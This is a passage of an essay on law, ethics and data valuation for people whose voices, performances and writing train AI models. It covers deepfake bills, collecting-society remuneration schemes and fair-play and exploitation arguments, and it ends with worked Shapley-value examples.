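An earlier version, the *Draft act amending the Copyright Act*, protects performers and everyone else in separate provisions. One bans making realistic digital imitations of a performance available to the public without the performer's consent. The other does the same for imitations of anyone's physical characteristics, such as face or voice. Both protections last until 50 years after the person's death. The general provision exempts satire and social criticism, unless they amount to misinformation that seriously endangers other people's rights or interests. Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026) describes a similar exception in the October bill. The draft adds only the performers' provision to the Copyright Act's section on compensation, so performers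 would have a clearer route to money than other people.

The drafters mainly wanted to get imitations off social media. Platforms are already expected under EU law to deal with illegal content once they know about it, and the draft would make clear that these imitations are illegal. But it regulates sharing and not training, so a company could train a voice model on a Danish singer without breaching either provision until somebody published a realistic imitation.

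The draft would also give ordinary performers' rights to artists who perform something other than a literary or artistic work. This could matter to a Danish voice artist in a position like Gayanne Potter's in the ScotRail dispute, because a list of sentences for a speech synthesiser may not count as a work.

The European Commission criticised the draft in a February 2026 letter, which COMMUNIA summarises in *European Commission echoes concerns about Danish copyright proposal on deepfakes*. The Commission objected that the draft does not define an imitation of a performance, and that the performers' right would last longer than EU law allows. The Danish authorities had explained an imitation as something likely to be confused with the real performance. The Commission pointed out that a deepfake carrying the label required by the EU's AI Act might not confuse anyone, and so might escape the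 ban.

In the United States, the NO FAKES Act would create a federal right over realistic digital replicas of a person's voice or appearance. The version senators reintroduced in April 2025 would cover everyone, whether or not they perform for a living. Under that version, a living person could license the right but not sell it, an adult's licence could last at most ten years, and heirs could inherit the right. Like the Danish draft, the bill targets replicas, so it would do little for a performer whose recordings trained a model that doesn't sound like any particular person.

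Performers in Britain have tried to use existing law. In February 2026, the British Equity Collecting Society (BECS), which collects money for actors and other screen performers, opted its members out of the EU's text and data mining exception, after they had voted to mandate it to defend their rights. AEPO-ARTIS's *BECS Acts to Protect Audiovisual Performers’ Rights from Unauthorised AI Training* presents the opt-out as a clear statement that developers need explicit permission to train on members' performances.

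The opt-out may have less effect than that suggests. A performer who has transferred her copying right to a producer may have nothing left to reserve. Performers, like forum posters, also rarely control the machine-readable signals on the sites that carry their work. In the Council of the European Union's *Policy questionnaire regarding lessons learned on Article 15 of the CDSM Directive* (2025), a draft summary of governments' views on copyright and AI, one country reported that several of its collecting societies had declared a similar opt-out and received no response. The summary also includes a proposal to change EU law so that collecting societies could opt out for their members, which suggests that their power to do so is uncertain now.

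### Should a voice be property?

The new Danish and American rights resemble intellectual property, which people can license and sometimes sell. Critics of these rights would rather rely on personality rights, which protect someone's dignity and privacy and usually stay with that person. Hugenholtz (2026), in *Deepfakes*, argues that intellectual property exists to reward people for creating things, and nobody creates her own face or voice. He also thinks making likenesses tradeable would encourage deepfakes. Under the EU's data protection rules, a person can withdraw her consent at any time, but someone who has licensed a property right is normally bound by the contract. Hugenholtz imagines technology companies buying up ordinary people's rights cheaply and selling deepfakes of the dead to their families.

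His criticism fits the Dutch parliament's bill better than the Danish one. The Dutch bill would generally allow people to license the right, which would last for 70 years after death. The Danish bill, as he describes it, requires strict consent for ordinary people and lets only performers transfer their right. In an earlier article, *Deepfake Bills in Denmark and the Netherlands* (Wolters Kluwer), he accepted that performers should control digital replicas of their performances but objected to giving everyone else a property right.

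Alma Eggers defends the property approach for performers in Verfassungsblog's *Copyrighting Voice and Image* (2026). Personality rights mainly help people stop unwanted uses, and courts have no settled way of valuing a voice when awarding damages. Performers already license their voices, so in her view the law should give them the tools copyright owners have. She would add strong moral rights, so that performers keep some control even after agreeing to commercial use.

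The best form of protection depends largely on what the contributor wants. Potter wanted her voice off the trains, so consent she could withdraw would have served her well. It would work against an audiobook narrator who would gladly license a clone, because few companies will pay much for a voice they might lose next week. Licences for a stated use and a limited time, with a ban on selling the right outright, would meet most of both needs. A personality right seems the better default for people who do not perform. Their voices have little market value, so a tradeable right would earn them almost no money, and they might sign it away in an app's terms.

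Another objection is that existing law is already adequate. EPRS (2026), the European Parliament's research service, notes that Denmark already bans identity theft and the unauthorised commercial use of personal images. A 2022 study for the Dutch justice ministry concluded that Dutch law had enough remedies and that the real difficulty was enforcing them against anonymous people abroad. Most of the governments in the Council's summary were cautious about an EU right in performers' likenesses, and several of them also identified enforcement as the problem. The Danish drafters can fairly reply that a rule that lets platforms recognise illegal content quickly is itself a means of enforcement. But such a rule does not help a performer find out whether a developer has trained on her recordings.

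### Where 100 dollars of digital radio royalties goes

Performers' rights have long produced payments, and American digital radio is a good example of who receives them. Satellite stations and internet services that choose the songs for their listeners can play any published recording without permission if they pay a royalty under a statutory licence. The law fixes how SoundExchange divides the money. The table shows how $100 is divided after SoundExchange deducts its costs.

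| Recipient | Share of $100 |
|---|---|
| Owner of the recording, often a record company | $50.00 |
| Featured artist | $45.00 |
| Session musicians, through a fund | $2.50 |
| Backing and session vocalists, through the same fund | $2.50 |

Each member of a four-piece band would get $11.25. If five session musicians and two backing singers had also performed on the track, and the fund divided the money track by track, each musician would get 50 cents and each singer $1.25. The songwriter receives a separate royalty.

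Performers receive their half whether or not they own the copyright. SoundExchange pays the featured artist directly, so a record company cannot keep the money to recover an advance. Session musicians also receive a share, even though they normally gave up any claim to the recording in return for a fee. If Congress had left both groups to bargain with the record companies, the session musicians would probably have received nothing.

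The statutory licence covers only part of the market. On services such as Spotify, where listeners choose the songs, record companies negotiate the licences and artists receive whatever their contracts specify. Session players usually get no share. AM and FM stations pay songwriters but owe performers nothing. In Britain, by contrast, broadcasters pay to play records, and the collecting society PPL divides the money equally between record companies and performers.

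### Buy-outs and what performers earn

A buy-out is a contract in which a performer transfers all her rights in a performance for a single payment. According to the Wolters Kluwer article on performers' rights, production and record companies offer performers standard take-it-or-leave-it terms, and streaming services in particular increasingly expect a buy-out. British law lets performers transfer their economic rights and provides no mechanism for getting them back. It also lets them waive the right to a credit.

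A stronger right against copying may not benefit a performer who has signed a buy-out. If a developer needs permission to train on a television series, it asks the producer, who keeps the fee. Some contracts predate generative AI but are worded broadly enough to cover it. The Council's summary records complaints about such contracts, and about clauses that give producers or AI companies extensive rights without separate pay. A few countries reported collective agreements that require consent and extra pay for digital replicas, but these are not yet standard.

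Low and irregular earnings help to explain why performers accept these terms. Nearly 6,000 British musicians answered the 2023 Musicians' Census, run by the charity Help Musicians and the Musicians' Union. They earned an average of £20,700 a year from music, and 43% earned less than £14,000. In the same year, the American union SAG-AFTRA said that about 86% of its members earned less than $26,470 under its contracts, too little to qualify for its health plan. Many members work only occasionally, so that figure is a poor guide to what full-time actors earn, but it does show that few people in the profession can afford to turn down a job over one clause.

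The average also hides a very uneven distribution. The Wolters Kluwer article notes that in creative work generally, a few stars take a large share of the earnings. A star can refuse a buy-out or charge a great deal for a digital replica. A background vocalist has the same legal rights, but she may lose the session if she refuses.

### Payment without tracing each use

Lawmakers have dealt with weak bargaining power before by giving performers a right to payment that they cannot sign away. Since 1992, EU law has given performers who transfer their rental right an unwaivable claim to equitable remuneration whenever someone rents out the recording or film. Spain applies the same idea to online services that offer films and music on demand. In both cases the producer can license the work freely, but the performer can still claim payment.

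The EU made a similar rule for session musicians in 2011, when it extended protection for sound recordings from 50 years to 70. Many of these musicians had sold their rights for a one-off fee and would have gained nothing from the extension. Record companies therefore have to set aside 20% of certain revenues from the extra years for these musicians, who cannot waive their right to the money.

Levies go further and need no record of individual uses. When tape recorders became common, rightsholders could not find out who was copying which song at home. In 1965 Germany became the first country to allow private copying and put a charge on recording equipment to pay for it. Many European countries now add a small sum to the price of phones or storage devices. Collecting societies divide the proceeds among authors, performers and producers, using evidence such as sales and airplay to estimate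 what people copied.

A levy can therefore pay someone without proof that anyone copied her work. This makes it attractive for AI, where copying is hard to prove because developers train on enormous collections and disclose little about them. A levy also would not require working out how much one recording improved a model, which is even harder.

### Applying these rules to AI training

Performers' organisations want an unwaivable claim of this kind for AI. BECS's *Performers call upon the EU institutions to guarantee performers fair remuneration* asks for a right to remuneration that collecting societies would manage, whether or not anyone had opted out of text and data mining. It also asks for compensation for past training and fuller disclosure of what developers use. Some views in the Council's summary favour placing the charge on AI output instead. Under one proposal, people who use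 AI output as a substitute for protected works would pay, rather than the companies that build the models.

Many rightsholders oppose compulsory schemes because they expect to earn more by negotiating. In one EU country, they almost unanimously opposed compulsory collective management. Their objection is reasonable for a record company with a valuable catalogue, which can refuse a low offer and may have the money to sue. It is much weaker for an actor who has already sold her rights, since she has nothing to negotiate with. Half of the governments that replied knew of no generative AI licences in their countries, so the market that the objectors want to protect was still small in 2025.

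Performers might also end up trading a right to refuse for a small fee. BECS tries to avoid this by asking for payment in addition to the opt-out. That would work for performers who still hold the right to refuse. If a producer holds it, the performer would gain money but no control. A legislator could also weaken the opt-out later by arguing that performers were now being paid.

The sums would probably be modest. Suppose, with invented figures, that a country charged AI companies 1% of $5 billion in annual revenue and reserved the resulting $50 million for the music industry. If half went to the owners of recordings, as on American digital radio, and 250,000 performers shared the rest equally, each would receive $100 a year, which for most would not replace the income from even one lost recording session. A higher rate would raise more, but developers might pass it on to their customers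 or, if the charge depended on where training took place, train elsewhere. One government in the Council's summary suggested that some sectors could lose more work than any simple remuneration scheme could make up for.

Deciding how to divide the money is probably the hardest part. Collecting societies can use airplay to see which songs people listened to, but not which recordings a model learned most from. A speech model may learn more from thousands of hours of obscure audiobooks than from one famous narrator. If societies relied on their existing data, the money would go to performers who are already successful. Defenders can reply that private copying levies have always rested on estimates, and that imprecise payment is better than none. This is persuasive if the aim is to support performers as a group, but less so if it is to pay each performer what her contribution was worth. Legislators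 could at least reserve a fixed share for session performers, as Congress did for digital radio, and make it larger than the 5% Congress set.

Collecting societies also have their own interests, and the Council's summary records a fear that dominant ones would take control of a compulsory scheme. But these societies are the bodies that already hold performers' names and bank details. Independent audits and published rules for dividing the money would reduce the risk, though they would add to the costs deducted from each payment.

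A scheme run through these societies would pay only people the law recognises as performers. A voice actor reading a script would probably qualify. Justin Brewer, whose confidential conversation Otter recorded, would not, even if the company had trained on his voice in the same way. Someone who had spent years answering questions on a forum would not qualify either, and neither would Ricardo Levario, who rewrote a chatbot's answers for an hourly wage.

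## Moral grounds for a claim where the law gives none

Contributors left out of performers' schemes may have a good claim that the law fails to recognise, or they may have no good claim at all. The answer depends on what a developer owes them morally, whatever a court would enforce. Writers on AI and on older disputes have suggested at least five reasons why a developer might owe them something: their authority over their own voices and bodies, a fair return for their labour, fair play towards people who cooperate, a share in benefits drawn from their persons, and the injury of having to compete with a product made from their own work. These arguments cover different people and would entitle them to different things.

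### Authority over one's own voice

The simplest argument starts from the premise that each adult decides what others may do with her body and with things that identify her as closely, such as her face and voice. A second premise is that her permission counts only if she roughly understands what she is permitting. Making a synthetic copy of her voice is one of the uses that needs permission, so a developer who makes one without her informed consent wrongs her, even if she loses no money and has no property right in her voice.

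Gayanne Potter apparently signed over to ReadSpeaker the right to use her voice for AI without knowing it, but on this argument her signature does not settle whether she has a moral claim. ReadSpeaker could reply that people often sell rights whose later uses they cannot foresee, as film actors did before television. But a film shown on television contains the performance the actor gave, whereas Iona reads out sentences that Potter never recorded, and people who know her hear them in her voice.

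The argument also covers Brewer, for a slightly different reason. He has authority over who may listen to his confidential conversation and keep a recording of it. He can therefore object even though nobody will hear his voice in Otter's product, and whether or not the recording improved any model.

Forum posters have a weaker case. The Prindle Institute's *Who Should Own the Products of Generative AI?* argues that people who posted before generative AI was widely known could not have consented to training, even tacitly. That is probably true, but it matters only if their consent was needed, and people who publish something generally accept that readers will use it in ways they didn't foresee. Someone who wrote about her illness under her own name has more reason to object than someone who explained how to bleed a radiator. Annotators gain almost nothing from the argument, because a rating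 reveals little about the person who gave it.

Many people sound alike, so if Scarlett Johansson's authority extended to every voice resembling hers, an actress who happened to sound like her could not sell her own voice. A sensible version of the argument therefore covers recordings of a person and deliberate attempts to pass for her, but not an accent or a pitch. It supports her control over how her voice is used, including what a clone of it says. It entitles her to payment only if she chooses to charge for permission, and it gives her no say over how a chatbot behaves.

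### Fair return for labour

*AI Art is Theft* (Goetze, 2024) argues that AI image generators involve an unethical kind of labour theft. Arguments like this often draw on John Locke's idea that people come to own things by working on them. In a strong version, workers have a right to the full value of what they produce, so developers take what belongs to them by turning their work into a valuable model and giving nothing back. A right to the full value is hard to defend, because a model's value also comes from chips, electricity and engineering. A weaker premise, that people whose work benefits someone else deserve a fair return, is easier to accept, but it requires an account of what is fair.

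The philosopher Alan Wertheimer pointed out that someone who is exploited, or taken unfair advantage of, may agree to the deal and even gain from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) gives the example of a seller who charges a lost desert hiker $1,000 for a bottle of water. The hiker survives, but the seller has still taken unfair advantage. The argument for annotators is that a company wrongs workers if it gets their labour cheaply by relying on their desperation or ignorance, and some annotators accept their terms because they have few other options or cannot find out what their work is for. The company therefore owes those annotators better terms, even though they agreed to the existing ones.

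Whether both sides gain equally is an unreliable test of fairness. Suppose, with invented figures, that an hour of rating is worth $60 to a company and that a rater would do it for as little as $12, so the deal creates a gain of $48. At a wage of $20, the rater gets $8 of this and the company gets $40. An equal split would require a wage of $36. In the desert case, the same test would wrongly make the hiker the exploiter, because if he values his life at a million dollars, he keeps 99.9% of the gain from the sale.

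Wertheimer proposed a different standard, the price in a hypothetical competitive market where neither side can take special advantage of the other's ignorance or need. Pay for annotation could fail this test if only a few companies buy ratings, or if confidentiality terms stop raters from comparing their pay. Critics answer that people may fairly profit from knowledge they worked to acquire, and that pressure does not always make a price unfair. For example, someone who forgot her lunch will pay more for a sandwich, but the seller does nothing wrong. Whether annotators are exploited may then depend largely on why they have so few options. If the reason is an earlier injustice, some philosophers would call the arrangement exploitative even if every employer pays the going rate.

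Employers can also object that annotators have already received the return they agreed to. GlobalLogic had no duty to hire Levario, and it gave him a job he preferred to his alternatives. This objection relies on what philosophers call the non-worseness claim, that a company cannot act worse by benefiting someone through a deal he accepts than by ignoring him. The claim seems plausible, but most philosophers who write about exploitation doubt it. An employer who need not hire anyone still wrongs the women he hires if he pays them less than men for the same work, even if they are glad of the jobs. Once he chooses to deal with them, he has to deal with them fairly. This reply shows that agreement does not make a wage fair, but showing that a particular wage is unfair requires evidence about wages and bargaining power.

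Philosophers also disagree about what makes such deals wrong. Ferguson, in *Exploitation's Grounding Problem*, challenges the common view that they are wrong because they are unfair. In earlier work, he argued that an exploiter must gain unfairly and also believe, or be in a position where he ought to believe, that his gains wrong the other person. On this account, a developer that hires annotators through a contractor and never asks what the contractor pays cannot plead ignorance, since it ought to have asked.

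Money may be only part of a fair return. Tattle, an Indian organisation, paid people to help build datasets for online safety. *Can Data Work be Reparative?* (2026) reports that most of those interviewed were satisfied with their pay and cared more about the project's goals. Tattle also shared out the money left over at the end, an extra 932 rupees (about $10.50) per workshop. The participants knew what their work was for, though people who volunteer for such a project are probably not typical annotators.

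The argument that work deserves a fair return supports payment, and it can also support credit. *Dream machine* (2026) describes a demand that the creators whose work shaped an AI output be identifiable and, where appropriate, paid. The argument fits annotators best, followed by performers who accept buy-outs because they cannot afford to refuse. It is weaker for forum posters, who did their work without expecting a wage, and for people in a transcribed meeting, who were not working for the transcription company. A fair return also does not include a say in the model's behaviour, just as a fair wage does not give a builder a vote on how the owners furnish the house.

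### Why annotators and people transcribed have different complaints

Levario knew he was working on an AI product and did it for money. If he has a complaint, it is about the terms, such as low pay or secrecy. Brewer was talking to other people for his own reasons and had no agreement with Otter. He objects to the company keeping the conversation at all, so paying him $20 for each hour of it would not answer his complaint. Asking Levario to tick a consent box would not answer his either, since he consented when he took the job.

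One recording can give rise to complaints about both consent and pay. Suppose a call centre lets an AI company train a voice agent on its calls. The caller can object that nobody asked her permission. The employee who answered may have agreed in her contract to be recorded, but she can object that her employer is using her skill to build a product without paying her extra.

### Fair play and the forum

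In 1955 the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart argued that people who restrict their own liberty in a joint enterprise have a right to similar restraint from those who benefit. John Rawls developed the idea in 1964. Simmons (1979), in *The Principle of Fair Play*, quotes both versions. Rawls's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A just scheme of cooperation benefits its members, but only if nearly everyone does their part.
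2. Doing one's part involves some sacrifice or restraint.
3. A person could enjoy the benefits without doing his part, provided the others did theirs.
4. Anyone who accepts the benefits under these conditions therefore owes it to the others to do his part.

A good forum fits this description fairly well. Members answer strangers' questions, follow the rules and remove spam, mostly without pay, and in return they can get their own questions answered. A developer that copies the archive benefits from this work without doing any of it.

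Robert Nozick objected in 1974 that people cannot put others under an obligation by giving them benefits they did not ask for. He imagines that 364 of your neighbours set up a public address system and take turns to spend a day broadcasting music and funny stories. You sometimes open your window to listen. After 138 days it is your turn. Nozick thinks you may refuse, because you might rather have had no broadcasts than give up a day. Forum posters likewise put their answers online without any developer asking them to.

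Simmons replies that receiving a benefit differs from accepting one. Nozick's listener only received a benefit, because he could not help hearing the broadcasts. In Simmons's example, a man refuses to help with a neighbourhood well and then quietly takes water from it. He has accepted the benefit and owes his share of the work. A developer that sends crawlers to copy a forum is much more like the man at the well than the listener, because it makes some effort to obtain the benefit.

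The developer's fair share is harder to determine. Fair play usually requires people to follow the scheme's own rules, as when a passenger buys a ticket even though nobody checks. On Stack Overflow, a site for programmers' questions, contributors license their answers on condition that others credit them and share adaptations under similar terms. A developer's share there might be to give credit and keep some of its work open. On most forums, however, readers have no duties, and a developer can ask why it should owe more than the millions of people who read answers and never write any. Simmons thinks burdens should be proportional to benefits, and a company selling a chatbot benefits far more than a reader with a cold radiator. Its chatbot may also draw people away from the forum, which ordinary readers do not do.

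Fair play therefore gives people who post on a forum a reasonable claim to credit, or to some contribution to its upkeep, and it gives forums some control through the rules they set. It doesn't cover everything on the web, since someone who posts holiday photographs isn't part of a scheme of shared sacrifice. It also gives little support to Levario, who had a contract with the company rather than a cooperative arrangement, or to performers and people in meetings. Even forum members could claim a say in the forum's rules but hardly in a chatbot's values.

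### Moore's cells

Another argument is that a person should have a share of the benefits when someone else makes a valuable product from her body or traits and could not have made it without her. The argument applies if she neither gave the material for that purpose nor received anything for it. A patient made a claim much like this before the Supreme Court of California in *Moore v. Regents of University of California* (1990).

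John Moore had leukaemia. In 1976 his doctor at UCLA, David Golde, recommended removing his spleen. According to Moore, Golde had already arranged to use parts of it for research. Until 1983 Moore travelled from Seattle to give further samples, including blood, bone marrow and sperm, because Golde told him this was necessary for his health. Golde meanwhile developed a line of self-reproducing cells from Moore's white blood cells, and the university patented it. A biotechnology company agreed to pay Golde and the university at least $330,000 over three years. When Moore asked whether his cells had commercial value, Golde and others told him they had none. The court assumed that these allegations were true to decide whether they supported a claim.

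The majority held that Moore could sue Golde for concealing his research and financial interests, but not for conversion, the wrongful taking of another's property. It reasoned that Moore had not expected to keep his cells and that the patented line was a product of the researchers' skill. The judges also worried about scientists who received cell samples in good faith. Conversion does not depend on fault, so they might have been liable for a failure of consent they knew nothing about. The ruling protected Moore's authority over his treatment but gave him no share as an owner.

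Justice Mosk, dissenting, accepted that the cell line was mainly the researchers' achievement but argued that fairness required giving Moore some of the profits, because the cell line would not have existed without him. Justice Broussard, who dissented in part, noted that the ruling still allowed a market in human tissue and stopped only Moore from profiting, while the defendants kept their gains. Justice Arabian joined the majority because he was uneasy about a right to sell one's tissue, but he mentioned a proposed law under which researchers would share profits with their subjects at a fixed rate. This arrangement resembles the equitable remuneration that performers receive.

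### The Lacks settlements

In 1951 doctors at Johns Hopkins Hospital took cells from Henrietta Lacks's tumour without her consent, and laboratories have used the resulting HeLa line ever since. PBS's *Novartis settles with Henrietta Lacks estate over use of her cancer cells* reports that Johns Hopkins says it never sold the cells or profited from them, but many companies have patented ways of using them. Her estate has sued several of these companies for unjust enrichment, which is a gain at someone else's expense that justice requires the recipient to repay.

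Thermo Fisher settled in 2023 and Novartis in February 2026. The estate has also resolved its case against Viatris, according to the law firm Seeger Weiss' *Henrietta Lacks*, while its suit against Ultragenyx continues. Fierce Pharma's *Novartis settles 18-month-old lawsuit from estate of Baltimore woman* reports that the estate alleges Ultragenyx used the cells as a "factory" for gene therapies.

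The settlements are weak evidence that the companies owed the estate anything, because the companies have not disclosed the terms and may have settled simply to avoid bad publicity. But the estate did obtain settlements from companies that had not taken the cells themselves. Its lawyers argued that Thermo Fisher kept selling HeLa products long after their origin was well known. This partly answers the Moore majority's worry about innocent researchers, because a company that knows how its material was obtained is not innocent in the same way as a researcher who doesn't.

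### From cells to voices and text

Moore had argued that if people have rights in their names and faces, they must have rights in their genes. The court replied that the researchers wanted to make lymphokines, immune-system proteins that have the same structure in everyone. This reasoning went against Moore but favours Potter, whose voice is distinctive enough for a friend to recognise. It does not favour Brewer, because a transcription model learns from him how people pronounce English words, which millions of others could have taught it. A forum poster's advice about radiators is just as widely known.

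Mosk's argument depends on Moore having been indispensable. Potter, if the voice is hers, was indispensable to Iona, but a large language model would work just as well without any particular forum post. The argument that sources deserve a share is therefore most plausible for performers whose voices a company has cloned. Posters and people in meetings could claim a share only as a group.

Developers share datasets much as laboratories share cell lines, so the majority's concern about innocent recipients applies here too. Mosk thought researchers could solve this by keeping a record of the patient's consent with each sample. This would also work for studio recordings, but it would be much harder for billions of web pages.

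The court's remedy applies poorly to AI training. Moore could sue because a doctor owes his patient special loyalty, including a duty to disclose conflicts of interest, but Otter owes Brewer no such duty. Mosk also appealed to the dignity of the human body. That argument has some force for a voice but little for a forum post, since copying a post does nothing to anyone's body.

Some lawyers would apply unjust enrichment directly to AI training. Li and Lee (2026), in *Unjust enrichment as a remedy for AI’s unauthorised use of protected data*, argue that the doctrine covers a wrong distinct from infringing intellectual property or privacy. *Can AI be Consentful?* (2025) gives the example of a company that builds a synthetic voice from thousands of people's recordings, perhaps collected through virtual assistants. The gains go mainly to the company and its customers.

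But people often gain from others without owing them anything, as a bookshop does when a popular café opens next door. Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan (2025), in *Generative AI Training as Unjust Enrichment*, therefore separate rightful enrichment from wrongful and unjust enrichment. Someone who wants a share has to explain why the developer's gain is unjust, and the usual explanations are that nobody asked her or nobody paid her for her work. The argument from benefit thus relies largely on authority or labour. It adds a claim to part of the profits instead of a fixed fee. It does not entitle her to a say in the model's behaviour, and it would let her stop a use only if she could also show that the use needed her consent.

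### Competing with one's own work

A voice actor may lose jobs to a clone trained on her recordings. The moral argument is that nobody should take a person's work without her agreement and use it to make a substitute that deprives her of her living. Some developers do this, so they owe compensation to the people they displace, or should have asked them first. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) argues that a model can threaten a creator's livelihood by imitating her style, even if it never reproduces her words. *Dream machine* describes the result as a transfer of wealth from many working creators to a few technology companies and their shareholders.

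Competition is normally permissible even when it ruins someone. A baker has no complaint if a better bakery opens across the street, but she may have one if it uses recipes copied from her private notebook. Creators say that developers have done something similar. The comparison is imperfect for published work, which anyone may read.

It is more troubling that people can lose work to AI whether or not they contributed to it. A narrator whose recordings no developer ever used can lose as much work to synthetic voices as one whose recordings trained them. A claim based on lost income therefore belongs equally to both, while one based on the use of recordings depends again on the arguments from authority or labour. The best reply is that the contributor suffers both wrongs, because a company has made her help to replace herself. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) observes that imitation can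 make the connection to the original workers more apparent. This seems a good reason to compensate contributors first, but the other narrator still needs help.

The argument from lost income supports both payment and control, because a veto is more useful before the jobs disappear. It fits performers best. It could also cover annotators whose ratings train a model to do the rating, and call-centre staff whose calls train a voice agent. Forum posters and most people in meetings earned nothing from their words, so they have no income to lose.

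### Learning from what is public

Developers' best general defence is that everyone may learn from public material. The venture capital firm a16z's *Preserving the Freedom to Learn in AI* argues that readers are free to learn from whatever publishers choose to make available, and to use what they learn to create new works and technology. A novelist who learned from Hemingway owes his estate nothing. If training, like the novelist's reading, extracts patterns instead of storing copies, the developer would seem to owe nothing either. The Prindle Institute article acknowledges that denying this risks giving teachers a claim over everything their students write.

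One response is that people have a right to learn and machines do not. Bozenhard (2026), in *Inspirational Responsibility, Intellectual Property, and AI Training*, discusses two arguments for this by the philosopher James McIntyre. The first is that freedom of thought outweighs any right creators might have to stop people learning from their work, but a model has no freedom of thought to protect. McIntyre doubts that creators have such an extensive right. His second argument compares a website to a gallery that lets visitors look at paintings but forbids photography. Bozenhard objects that this protects the gallery's owner and not the painter, who usually has little bargaining power. The argument would likewise protect Reddit rather than the people who post there, who have little bargaining power either.

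Bozenhard himself suggests that people can answer for how they use others' work and models cannot. A plagiarist, for example, deserves blame, and James Joyce deserves praise for what he made of the *Odyssey*. This is a real difference, but the people who choose a model's training data can answer for their choices. Bozenhard replies that responsibility may then be spread too widely. Yet thousands of people help to build an aircraft, and the manufacturer still answers for it. He also leaves open what right his idea would give creators.

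A more convincing reply appeals to the scale of AI training. *Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use* proposes a new right for copyright holders over AI training because AI systems can process vast amounts of material. People let one another learn freely partly because each reader can absorb only so much and is likely to be read, taught or hired in turn. A developer can copy most of a profession's published work and sell the result to all of that profession's customers. But people who use a chatbot are often learning too, and letting every author veto training would make that harder. This is a stronger objection to a veto than to a modest payment.

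The defence is strong against a claim from someone who published a radiator tip for anyone to read. It does not justify keeping Brewer's conversation, which was never public, and it has no bearing on what a company should pay the raters it hires.

### A negligible share of an indispensable whole

Suppose a million posts let a model answer questions about home repairs, and the model would do equally well if any single post were removed. If the developer paid each poster according to what it would lose without her post, every poster would get nothing, even though the developer needed the posts as a group.

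A similar problem arises with wages. On one definition, an employer exploits a worker by paying her less than her marginal product, the amount by which output would fall if she left. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, this amount usually shrinks as more people join, so identical workers would deserve different wages depending on when they started. Paying everyone the average avoids this but ignores differences in skill. Any of the more elaborate formulas would probably give a typical online poster very little.

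A contribution can matter morally even if its effect is tiny. Simmons imagines neighbours who agree not to water their lawns in the evening to protect the water pressure, though the pressure would hold even if half of them watered theirs. A neighbour who breaks the agreement treats the others unfairly because he benefits from their restraint. He could not excuse himself by saying that no particular neighbour's restraint was necessary. Likewise, a developer cannot reasonably dismiss each poster's claim in turn by saying that no particular poster's contribution was necessary.

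The moral case is clearer for one claim that posters hold together than for a million separate claims. *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* (2026) makes a similar point about recordings of brain activity. One person's data is not enough to support an AI system, but data from tens of thousands of people can make a very valuable one possible, which raises the question of who should share in the benefits. A forum's members could, for example, receive money for the forum's upkeep without anyone working out what each post was worth.

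The larger the group of contributors, the less its claim depends on having contributed. Almost everyone who uses the internet has written something that a crawler could have copied. A fund that paid all of them equally would differ little from taxing developers and spending the money on the public. Such a tax may be a good idea, but the case for it would hardly change if some of the public had never posted anything.

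Claims to control do not shrink in the same way. Otter would need Brewer's permission to keep a confidential conversation even if the recording had not improved its model, and this claim is his alone. A group can agree on a price for its members' contributions more easily than it can consent for them. Even if everyone else on the call had been willing to accept payment, Brewer would still not have agreed to the recording.

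## Whether one person's contribution can be measured

Paying people according to their contributions requires separating each person's effect on a model from everyone else's. Researchers mainly use two definitions of that effect, which can give the same data very different values. For a large model, calculating either one exactly for every contributor would take too much computation to be practical.

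### Leave-one-out and the Shapley value

Both definitions start from a score for the model's performance, such as the percentage of test questions it answers correctly. A contributor's leave-one-out value is the score of the model trained on everybody's data, minus the score of a model trained without hers. If the first model scores 90 and the second 88, her value is 2.

The Shapley value is a contributor's average added value over every order in which the contributors could have joined. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised it in 1953 as a way of dividing the proceeds of cooperation, and Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, applied it to machine learning. The formula is:

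φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here φᵢ is the value of contributor i, and n is the number of contributors. S is any group of contributors that does not include i, and |S| is the number of people in it. S can be empty. An exclamation mark means multiplying a whole number by every smaller one down to 1, so 3! is 6. By definition, 0! is 1. The first bracket is the fraction of all joining orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. The score of a model trained only on the group's data is v(S), and v(S ∪ {i}) is the score after i joins, so the second bracket is the change in score when i joins. Σ means adding up the results for every possible S.

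Ghorbani and Zou argue that a fair valuation should give nothing to data that never changes the score, and equal amounts to two people whose data would add the same to the score of any group. If the score is a sum of separate scores, a person's value should be the sum of her values on each. The usual fourth condition is that everyone's values add up to the total. *Data Banzhaf* (2022) notes that only the Shapley value meets all four conditions, and that a rule can rank data by quality without meeting the fourth. A payment scheme needs the fourth condition more, because the shares have to use up the money available.

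### Two people with the same data

Suppose A and B supply identical data. A model trained on no data scores 0, and a model trained on A's data, B's data, or both scores 60. C supplies different data that always adds 30, so a model trained on all three people's data scores 90.

If A leaves, B's copy remains and the score stays at 90, so A's leave-one-out value is 90 − 90 = 0. B's is 0 for the same reason. If C leaves, the score falls to 60, so C's value is 90 − 60 = 30. The three values add up to only 30, although the model scores 90.

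For the Shapley value, the contributors join one at a time in each of the six possible orders:

| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 60 | 0 | 30 |
| A, C, B | 60 | 0 | 30 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 60 | 30 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 60 | 30 |
| C, A, B | 60 | 0 | 30 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 60 | 30 |
| Average | 30 | 30 | 30 |

The formula gives the same answer. The group before A can be nobody, B alone, C alone, or both, with weights of 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3. A adds 60, 0, 60 and 0 to these groups, so the weighted sum is 20 + 0 + 10 + 0 = 30.

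Under the Shapley value, C gets as much credit as A because nobody else supplied C's data, even though it is worth only half as much as A's on its own. Under leave-one-out, A and B get no credit, although their data accounts for two-thirds of the score. If a hundred people had supplied A's data, each would have a Shapley value of 0.6 and a leave-one-out value of 0. Someone who explains on a forum how to bleed a radiator is in roughly this position, as is a speaker with a common accent in a large collection of recordings. A speaker of a rarely recorded dialect is more like C.

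### How researchers estimate these values

An exact Shapley calculation needs a trained model for every possible group of contributors. Three contributors form 8 groups, counting the empty one, and 30 form more than a billion. Ghorbani and Zou therefore sampled random joining orders and stopped adding data once more data hardly changed the model's score. This worked for small models trained on about a thousand patients' records, but it still required training many models.

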